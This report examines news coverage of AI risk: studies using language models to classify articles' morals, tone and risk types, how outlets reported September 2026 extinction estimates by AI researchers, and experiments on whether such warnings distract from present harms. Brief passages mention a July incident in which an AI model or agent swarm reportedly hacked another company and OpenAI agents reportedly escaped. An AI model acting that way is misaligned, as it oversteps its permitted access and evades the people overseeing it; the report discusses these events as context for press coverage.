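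To remove these, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, name each article's three central topics. They kept the 8,924 articles that had AI among those topics. For comparison, they added 1,000 rejected articles from each region, chosen at random, for a total of 12,924.

The researchers then had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash state the moral of each article in a sentence and reduce it to one to three keywords. For a story about a biased hiring program, the moral might be that companies should test software before relying on it, and the keywords might be "responsibility" and "fairness". The models also labelled the tone as positive, negative or neutral. Because a model's answer can change with the wording of a prompt, the researchers wrote eight versions of each prompt and picked one at random for each article.

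Human raters checked the keywords for 100 of the AI stories without knowing which model had produced them. They rated 96 per cent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 per cent of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant. These results are encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because several different keywords can be relevant to one story. The two models' rankings of the most common keywords had only low or moderate overlap. The raters did not check the tone labels.

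Words such as "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias" were especially characteristic of the North American stories, while "development", "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more typical of the other regions. Piper and Pearman counted a story as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words. The list includes "risk" and "safety", but also "trust", "privacy" and "transparency". A story arguing that a hospital should ask patients before sharing their records with an AI company could therefore count as cautionary. The label roughly means that AI calls for care, and a cautionary story need not predict a catastrophe.

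By this measure, cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI stories than in those from the other regions. The gap is more informative than the absolute level, which depends heavily on the model used to label the stories. Using GPT-4o instead of Gemini cut the odds of a cautionary label by about half, roughly the same as the difference between North American and Chinese stories. Piper and Pearman also analysed each model's labels separately and found the regional gap in both.

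### Alarm about AI or a habit of negative news

Piper and Pearman estimated that a North American story about AI had a 33.1 per cent chance of being negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other three regions. For the comparison stories, the North American figure was even higher, at 40.8 per cent, against 14.9 to 24.5 per cent elsewhere. This may mean that North American journalists write negatively about most things, rather than that they are unusually worried about AI.

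North American stories about AI were 18 to 20 points more negative than those from the other regions, and North American stories on other topics were 16 to 26 points more negative. If North American journalists were especially alarmed about AI, the gap should be clearly larger for AI stories, but it isn't.

The researchers also asked how much of the gap in cautionary morals remains between stories of the same tone. Suppose that in two countries 60 per cent of negative stories and 30 per cent of all others carry a cautionary moral. If half the stories in the first country are negative but only a fifth in the second, the overall shares will be

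0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 per cent, and

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 per cent.

The nine-point gap comes entirely from the difference in tone. In Piper and Pearman's data, controlling for tone removed about two-thirds of the gap, reducing it from 15.1 to 5.0 points. No single newspaper accounted for the rest, which stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when the researchers left out each one in turn. The remaining gap was mainly with China and India, since North American and Middle Eastern stories of the same tone were about equally likely to be cautionary.

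This makes a general habit of negative news the more likely explanation, but the way the researchers measured tone weakens the case. Their prompts asked how a story presented AI, not whether the story was negative. A model might well label a story negative because its moral was that AI is dangerous, and controlling for tone would then remove some of the alarm the researchers wanted to detect.

The comparison stories have a related problem, because the models had to judge how AI came across in articles that were hardly about it. If they followed the instruction strictly, the 40.8 per cent describes the tone of passing references to AI, not the general tone of the news. They may have judged the whole story instead, since "neutral" would otherwise have been the natural answer for most of these articles, but nobody has checked. The comparison articles also all came from a search for AI, so they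 are not a random sample of the news. A better test would compare the overall tone of AI stories with that of stories that don't mention AI.

Tone also varied by subject within North America. Stories about politics were the most negative, and those about media, entertainment and law also leaned negative. Stories about healthcare, semiconductors, retail and finance were generally more positive. This is what one would expect if journalists follow the conventions of each subject, such as covering conflict in politics and new treatments in medicine, rather than holding one fixed attitude to AI.

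Other research supports the regional difference, whatever its cause. Piper and Pearman report that Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues, who compared AI coverage in 12 countries in 2025, also found North American news relatively negative. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* describes a study of 12,000 articles from 2025 in which 57 per cent of global coverage was positive. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Carma, which sells media analysis, conducted the study, so the figure deserves some caution, but it fits with the low share of negative stories that Piper and Pearman found outside North America.

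The optimism of some newspapers in China and the Gulf may have more to do with their owners and readers than with how the local population feels about AI. China Daily, one of the two Chinese outlets in Piper and Pearman's sample, belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and supplied 700 of the 1,686 Chinese AI stories. English-language papers in China and the Gulf write largely for foreigners.

### How much coverage concerns extinction

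For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and had GPT-4o summarise every negative impact each one mentioned. GPT-4o found that 16,312 of the articles mentioned at least one. Two researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 of these summaries into types of risk, with almost perfect agreement, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

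The researchers defined existential risk as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The table below shows the share of the 16,312 articles that mentioned each type of risk, and how closely GPT-4o's labels matched human labels in a test. Precision is the share of the model's labels that were right, and recall is the share of real cases it found.

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles (%) | Precision | Recall |
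|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election misinformation | 50.6 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Content safety | Sexual images, hate speech, help with weapons | 8.3 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Existential | Extinction, collapse of civilisation | 7.2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
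| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

About 7 per cent of the articles that mentioned any harm from AI therefore mentioned an existential one. Of all 42,853 AI articles, the share was about 2.8 per cent. Even this is probably slightly too high. The human sample contained 38 existential impacts. GPT-4o found 36 of them but wrongly added another 12, for a total of 48. If it made errors at the same rate in the full collection, the corrected share of articles mentioning harm would be

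7.24 × 0.75 / 0.95 ≈ 5.7 per cent,

or about 2.2 per cent of all AI articles. This is a rough correction, because the test counted individual impacts, and one article can mention several. The prompt that the researchers published also contains a mistake. Its definition of existential threats is about unequal access to AI, which they seem to have copied from another category. GPT-4o evidently took its cue from the label, since it still found nearly every real case, but the mistake may explain some of the false ones.

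The figure includes any article that mentioned extinction as a possible harm, even in a single sentence, so articles mainly about extinction must be rarer still. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage focuses more on present, tangible harms than on warnings from public figures about superintelligence. That was true up to October 2024, but their data don't cover later news, including that of September 2026, when warnings of extinction made headlines.

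Allaham and colleagues found that 9.0 per cent of articles on AI's harms from Europe and the Middle East mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.7 per cent from North America. Yet in Piper and Pearman's study, North American coverage had the most cautionary morals. The two studies are only loosely comparable. Allaham and colleagues could collect only articles outside paywalls, while most of the newspapers in Piper and Pearman's North American sample charge for access. Almost all of Allaham and colleagues' Middle Eastern articles came from Israel, while Piper and Pearman's sample included none from Israeli outlets. Still, the result suggests that caution about AI and fear of extinction are separate in the news, as they are in polls.

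Anthis and colleagues studied the language of AI coverage on a much larger scale, using 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They took the text around each mention of AI, represented each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts had similar numbers, and then grouped related words. One group from Twitter, which they labelled "Existential Risk", included "take over", "destroy", "wipe out", "singularity" and also "utopia". People evidently use words for the best and worst outcomes in similar contexts, as they would if they often mentioned the two together.

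In the newspapers, the closest word group was "X-risk Campaigns", which included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". Journalists may therefore discuss the end of the world partly in connection with such weapons, a more familiar danger than superintelligence. Compared with Twitter, the newspapers gave relatively more space to the components of AI systems, such as smart home devices, and less to social issues. These word groups show which ideas occur together, but not how many articles are mainly about extinction.

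Anthis and colleagues also suggest that, as a warning spreads, "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may shrink to "superintelligence is coming", which could excite investors instead of worrying legislators. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings were critical in the decision to start the company. They did not measure how often this happens, and content analysis alone cannot show how readers react to a story.

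### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of right-leaning outlets' articles on AI's harms and 6.8 per cent of left-leaning outlets' articles on them. Environmental harm appeared in 0.7 per cent of the right-leaning outlets' articles and 2.4 per cent of the left-leaning outlets' articles. Centrist outlets reported less on nearly every type of risk than outlets further to the left or right. The researchers took the outlets' political leanings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources.

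The same three researchers examined American outlets more closely in a six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used a different classification of risks, with no separate category for extinction. The closest category, AI safety failures and limitations, also includes ordinary unreliability. About 20 per cent of the American articles that reported harm mentioned something in this category, so reading that figure as the share that mentioned extinction would be a large overestimate.

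Left-leaning outlets used this category mainly for systems that don't work well enough, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that might become too powerful and cause mass deaths, extinction or a loss of human control. The difference matters for policy because readers worried about unreliable chatbots may want better testing, while those worried about extinction may want companies to stop building more powerful systems. Allaham and colleagues based the contrast between outlets on examples and did not count the articles on each side.

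Judging by the broad categories of harm the study counted, extinction was not the main concern of right-leaning outlets either. Of their articles on harm, 43.1 per cent mentioned misuse by malicious actors and 36.1 per cent mentioned discrimination and toxic content. The complaints were often political, for example that the government would use AI to promote left-wing ideas or that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets worried about far-right propaganda and discrimination against people of colour. Economic and environmental harms appeared in only 25.7 per cent of the right-leaning outlets' articles, against 35 to 40 per cent in every other group. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets, so a few prolific websites could have shaped the results for that group.

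## How the press reported the extinction warnings of September 2026

Few of the AI articles that researchers collected up to 2024 mentioned human extinction. In September 2026 the subject made headlines in many countries, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and several well-known people in the field publicly supported his warning. Some of them gave a probability, which reporters then had to fit into a headline along with any qualifications the speaker had attached.

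### The statements in order

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why in a series of posts on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. In the posts, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. He was optimistic that companies could coordinate, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

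The posts spread very widely, though it is hard to say how many people read them. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, says 100 million people saw them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, gives more than 170 million views within days. Views outnumber readers because someone who reads a whole thread adds a view to every post in it. The Associated Press figure is probably too high, since one of Coxon's posts had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it.

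Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence that might arise from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* also quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who wrote that AI "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years.

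On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure. He said 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". The same day OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano had joined the board of its non-profit foundation, and Christiano published a statement about the risk of losing control of AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow its pace. President Trump dismissed the warnings, and by 14 September, according to Axios, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

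Many reporters gave the July break-in at Hugging Face as background, but they described it quite differently. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* described a single model that "went rogue" and hacked another company on its own, while the Los Angeles Times described a swarm of 700 agents trying to solve a problem. The CBS version makes the break-in sound more like a rebellion, and readers who had just learned of a 10 per cent chance of extinction may have taken it as a first sign of rebellion.

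### Five reports of Hubinger's estimate

The table compares IBTimes Australia's headline with Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026), the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* and the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* The last column shows whether each report mentions Hubinger's view that present models pose little risk.

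| Report | Figure in headline | Source given in headline | Time limit in headline | Low risk from present models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | More than 10% | Anthropic safety researcher | 10 years | Not mentioned |
| Maxwell | 10% | Anthropic researcher | 10 years | Mentioned |
| IBTimes Australia | Over 10% | Anthropic's safety lead | None | Mentioned |
| Financial Express | None | Anthropic researcher | Next decade | Mentioned |
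| L.A. Times | 10% | None | None | Not mentioned |

Maxwell dropped "more than", which turned a lower limit into an exact estimate. Her summary also says that the 10 per cent applies "without proper safeguards". Hubinger was plainly worried about the lack of a plan, but he did not state that condition, and adding it changes the meaning of the figure. A forecast with no conditions already includes the possibility that somebody finds good safeguards in time. If 10 per cent were the risk only when nobody does, the overall risk would be lower.

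The summary above the L.A. Times article attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers" and gives the period as "this decade". The article correctly attributes it to Hubinger and says "within the next decade". The error in the period may come from confusing Hubinger's estimate with Coxon's "end of the decade". A 10 per cent risk over the four years or so left in this decade is more than twice as high per year as the same risk over ten years.

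Tom's Hardware joked under its headline that Hubinger's figure was slightly below the New York Jets' chances of reaching the 2026 play-offs. Forecasters can check sports odds against thousands of earlier games, but they have no earlier cases of superintelligence to check his figure against. The joke therefore makes the figure seem measured, which he never claimed it was.

Financial Express was the most careful in attributing the estimate, telling readers that Anthropic had not officially assigned a 10 per cent probability to extinction and that Hubinger was giving a personal view. But it put quotation marks around a sentence that merges two of his. It also reassured readers that Anthropic's laboratory experiments did not show that today's systems could escape into the real world, although OpenAI's agents had escaped in July.

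CBS News asked Britain's AI Security Institute to comment on Coxon's claims. A government spokesperson answered that the institute worked closely with the companies and had just tested OpenAI's newest model, but did not say whether 10 per cent was too high or too low. The L.A. Times gave more space to disagreement. It reported that optimists expect people to notice and fix problems, as they did with the Y2K computer bug, and think AI would need human help to build and control things in the physical world. It named none of these optimists, but quoted David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI risk, as saying "We need to stop AI now."

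The L.A. Times article gave little attention to AI's benefits. It mentioned that AI had helped solve old mathematical problems and speed up scientific discovery, but in the same sentence it said that AI had helped design new viruses.

Other reports changed the claim more. The headline of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* says that companies know AI could kill everyone within a decade, which presents one employee's estimate as established fact. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Business Insider, attributed the 10 per cent to Coxon. On 17 September, the summary of Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) gave no number and said only that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". Leaving out the number avoids false precision, but readers cannot tell whether the researchers meant a 10 per cent chance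 or a 90 per cent chance.

The headlines that combine Hubinger's percentage with "could" are also ambiguous. A 10 per cent chance that AI *could* kill everyone might mean a 10 per cent chance that somebody builds a system able to do it, or a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. Hubinger most likely meant the second, since he was agreeing that people might die.

### Hinton's answer and Christiano's conditions

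Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he believed there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports his full answer, in which he said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" and that it would be very foolish to put the risk at 1 per cent. He may have meant that nobody has good enough evidence to be confident that the risk is small. Otherwise the two remarks are hard to reconcile, because someone who cannot estimate a risk cannot easily rule out a low figure.

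Hinton was reacting to a number the presenter had put to him, so his answer is weak evidence for it. He might also have found 5 or 20 per cent reasonable. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) pointed out that he had not offered the figure as a prediction. NDTV began its story by saying that he had called a risk of *more than* 10 per cent not unreasonable, but that was the presenter's wording and not quite Hinton's.

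His earlier statements make it hard to tell whether he had become more worried. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as once giving a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was more than 50 per cent. An estimate of 10 per cent in ten years is an increase on the first figure but looks like a large fall from the second, though in 2024 he gave no time limit and may not have meant only extinction.

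Infobae instead reported in its headline that Hinton had brought forward his estimates of extinction risk. He told Newsnight that he used to think "it" was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. But when he abandoned the 30-to-50-year estimate in 2023, he was talking about when AI would become smarter than people. If he meant the same thing on Newsnight, Infobae confused the arrival of such AI with the extinction it might cause. Hinton also described two possible futures, a very good one in which people learn to deal with the dangers in time and a very bad one in which they don't, and Infobae did report the good one.

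Christiano gave no percentage, but wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and in that case, he wrote, "most people could die". His claim depends on two conditions, and even if both are met, the outcome could fall short of extinction. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* includes both conditions in its text but not in its headline. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presents Christiano and Hinton as confirming the extinction warning, which overstates Christiano's position.

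### Three estimates on different scales

Klainerman collects three estimates given around this time by people who work or used to work at AI companies. The third is less certain than the others because he took it from a cryptocurrency news site.

| Person | Estimate of extinction | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | 10 years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
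| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

A journalist could easily rank them as 10, 50 and 70 per cent, with Hubinger the least worried. To see what is wrong with that, suppose that the risk is the same every year. A 10 per cent risk over ten years then works out at

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.0 per cent a year.

Irving's 50 per cent is about 6.7 per cent a year if he meant over ten years, but about 0.7 per cent a year if he meant over a century. If he meant any period longer than about 66 years, his yearly risk is lower than Hubinger's. Hubinger gave only a lower limit, so his best guess might be 11 per cent or 60 per cent.

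A steady yearly risk is also unrealistic. Hubinger thinks present models are fairly safe, so in his view most of the danger must come later, if somebody builds superintelligence. Assuming a steady risk would turn Williams's estimate of 70 per cent in three years into 98 per cent in ten, which he may not believe. He could think that the next three years are unusually dangerous and that the world will be much safer if it gets through them.

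Williams's condition matters at least as much as his time limit. His overall estimate also depends on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is, and on how much it would help. Suppose he thinks that either would cut the risk to 5 per cent. If he considers them 80 per cent likely, his overall estimate is

0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 5 = 18 per cent.

If he considers them only 20 per cent likely, it is

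0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 5 = 57 per cent.

Both are consistent with what he reportedly said. He could even be less pessimistic overall than Hubinger, depending on what Hubinger's "more than 10%" means.

The warnings sometimes differ in the outcome they describe, too. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what Marks meant by outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction. If Marks meant a permanent loss of human control, his statement covers much more than Hubinger's. Benthall also complains that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. He treats risk as the product of the hazard, exposure to it, and vulnerability, and argues that people who talk about extinction should specify all three.

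In November, Christiano said on Patel's podcast that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was estimating the chance that somebody builds such a system, not the chance that it overthrows anybody. A reader who compared his figure with Hubinger's 10 per cent could easily mistake it for a threefold increase in the risk of extinction.

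### The Palisade interviews

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, in The Jerusalem Post, used his remark to summarise the story.

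SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, stated near the top that Palisade's sample of interviewees was not representative, as Palisade itself had said. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams were over-represented. When SMARTmania wrote its report, Palisade had filmed 22 interviews and published 12. The only person from Anthropic among the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left the company.

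Such a process can make a minority view look like a consensus. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 100 put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more. If half of those 100 agree to an interview, but only 2 per cent of the other 900 do, the interviewer will speak to 50 worried employees and 18 others. About 74 per cent of the interviews will express a view that 10 per cent of the staff hold. The same applies to the replies Coxon received on X, because colleagues who thought he was wrong had less reason to post and were perhaps reluctant to argue with him in public.

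The interviews are better evidence of why people who fear extinction still work on AI. Nanda said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another to slow down, and that any of them could simply stop. Irving's claim directly challenges the reason Coxon said people at Anthropic give for continuing, that nobody else would act responsibly.

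SMARTmania compared the interviews with a survey published in September. The survey covered 1,489 AI researchers, a much broader sample, though only about a tenth of those invited answered.

### The charge of marketing

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and some critics found the timing of the warnings suspicious. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by the warnings but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Benthall noted that the danger had become urgent again just as the companies' products were taking off. The L.A. Times reported a related suspicion, that large AI companies want regulation because the rules would make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

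Coxon had anticipated this, writing that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. His resignation is some evidence that he was sincere, since he left a company shortly before its shares were due to go on sale and accused it of recklessness. It is weaker evidence that the people who stayed were sincere. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, but he used his post to say that the company had no plan for its most important safety problem, which seems unlikely to attract investors. A cynic could still argue, as Bender and Hanna do, that such warnings advertise the product's power.

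Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Marks wrote that the more senior Anthropic's employees are, the more worried they tend to be. That may be because senior people know more, but they probably also own more shares, so his remark won't persuade anyone who already doubts their motives.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes the opposite conclusions people draw from AI developers expressing the most extreme concern. Some take it as proof that the danger is real, while others think the companies want an excuse to slow down a ruinously expensive race. The essay argues that both sides neglect the specific ways AI could cause a disaster, and that software can do terrible damage without any will of its own.

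Klainerman is also sceptical of the warnings, but his argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Hubinger's fear rests on recursive self-improvement, and Klainerman argues that nothing built so far comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Existing systems improve parts of themselves within limits and towards goals that people have set. In August Anthropic itself had described the risk of catastrophic harm from automated AI research as low, but said it was less confident of this than before because it was "seeing early signs of potential acceleration".

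## Experiments on whether warnings about extinction change what people think

Polls taken after the warnings of September 2026 cannot easily show how the warnings affected public opinion, because people who follow news about AI differ from those who don't, and much else happened in the same weeks. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by using chance to decide who reads a warning. The groups should then be alike before they read, so researchers can attribute a clear difference afterwards to the warning. Some of the best-known studies of extinction warnings had no such comparison group, so their results are harder to interpret.

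### The distraction hypothesis

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). This view, called the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, false news and faked sexual images. Hanna and Bender made the same argument that year and added that the distraction suits technology companies.

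According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyber attacks and disinformation. Ministers have limited time and money, so these concerns could distract them even if they don't distract newspaper readers.

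Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that companies then neglect present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether each step causes the next. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment instead, and the faster development that followed may have made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, companies would not necessarily neglect present harms, because these can damage their brands.

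### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All 10,800 were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The samples were balanced by gender and ideology but not drawn at random from the population. Random sampling matters less here than in a poll because the aim was to compare groups within the sample, but other kinds of people might react differently.

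Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated various outcomes. In February, they rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this "capability" question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In June they asked all three questions.

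The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, they could expect three or four false alarms even if no headline had any effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The adjusted p-values allow for this.

| What participants rated | Month | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
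|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability, present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
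| Capability, present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines probably made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The increases of 0.28 and 0.25 are about 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's full range. However, both were measured with the question that Hoes and Gilardi had come to distrust.

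If warnings about extinction distracted people from AI's present harms, concern about those harms would fall. The only fall was in May, when people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. In June the same question showed a small rise. The range inferred from the June p-value runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely. It isn't clear why the two months differ, but half the people in May were British, and each person in May rated only one statement of each type, while those in June rated them all.

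In February, the headlines about existential risk increased concern about present harms. Perhaps any alarming story about AI makes people think worse of it generally. People in all groups thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms and more likely to cause them than existential ones.

The ratings do not fully test whether one worry crowds out another, because participants could rate both dangers 9 out of 10. They did not have to choose between them, as a newspaper must choose between stories for its front page. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings in the earlier experiments, but their published test of the hypothesis uses the ratings.

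In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the same experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The evidence supports Hoes's more careful claim. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, count the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open how warnings affect agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

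Suppose a government has £10 million for AI research and moves half of it from work on biased hiring software to work on superintelligence. The public may be as worried about bias as before, so a survey would not show the change. To find it, researchers would have to study budgets, committee agendas and the work of regulators' staff. They might instead find that fear of extinction brought in new money that also helped with present harms. Before late 2024, so few news articles mentioned extinction that it had little chance to crowd out other subjects in the news.

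### An evening at Harvard

An hour of argument might change people's minds more than reading five headlines. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the book's case at Harvard University. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took audience questions for another 13. Kestin objected, among other things, that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing.

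In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints.

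Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Kestin and Soares also report a larger rise in the median, from 50 to 70 per cent, but people answered in ranges, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to the next. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

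The change depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up (%) | Same (%) | Moved down (%) | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 40 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 52 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 75 | 3 | +3 |
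| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 | −4 |

The natural explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the talk may have decided they had known little beforehand. The fall among self-described experts is based on two people.

Kestin and Soares measure the strength of their evidence with likelihood ratios. Nine of the 15 people with a little familiarity changed their answers, all upwards. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, all nine would move up once in 2⁹ = 512 times, so the ratio is 512 to 1. For the whole group it is 3,734 to 1. These ratios are good evidence that the answers rose by more than chance would explain, but not that the arguments caused the rise.

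One alternative explanation is a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think the researcher wants. After an hour with a speaker who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, most people could probably guess which answer he hoped for. Anonymous polling reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The study also had no control group. If the researchers had randomly sent half the audience to a lecture on another subject and asked them the same questions twice, they could have measured how much answers change without the talk.

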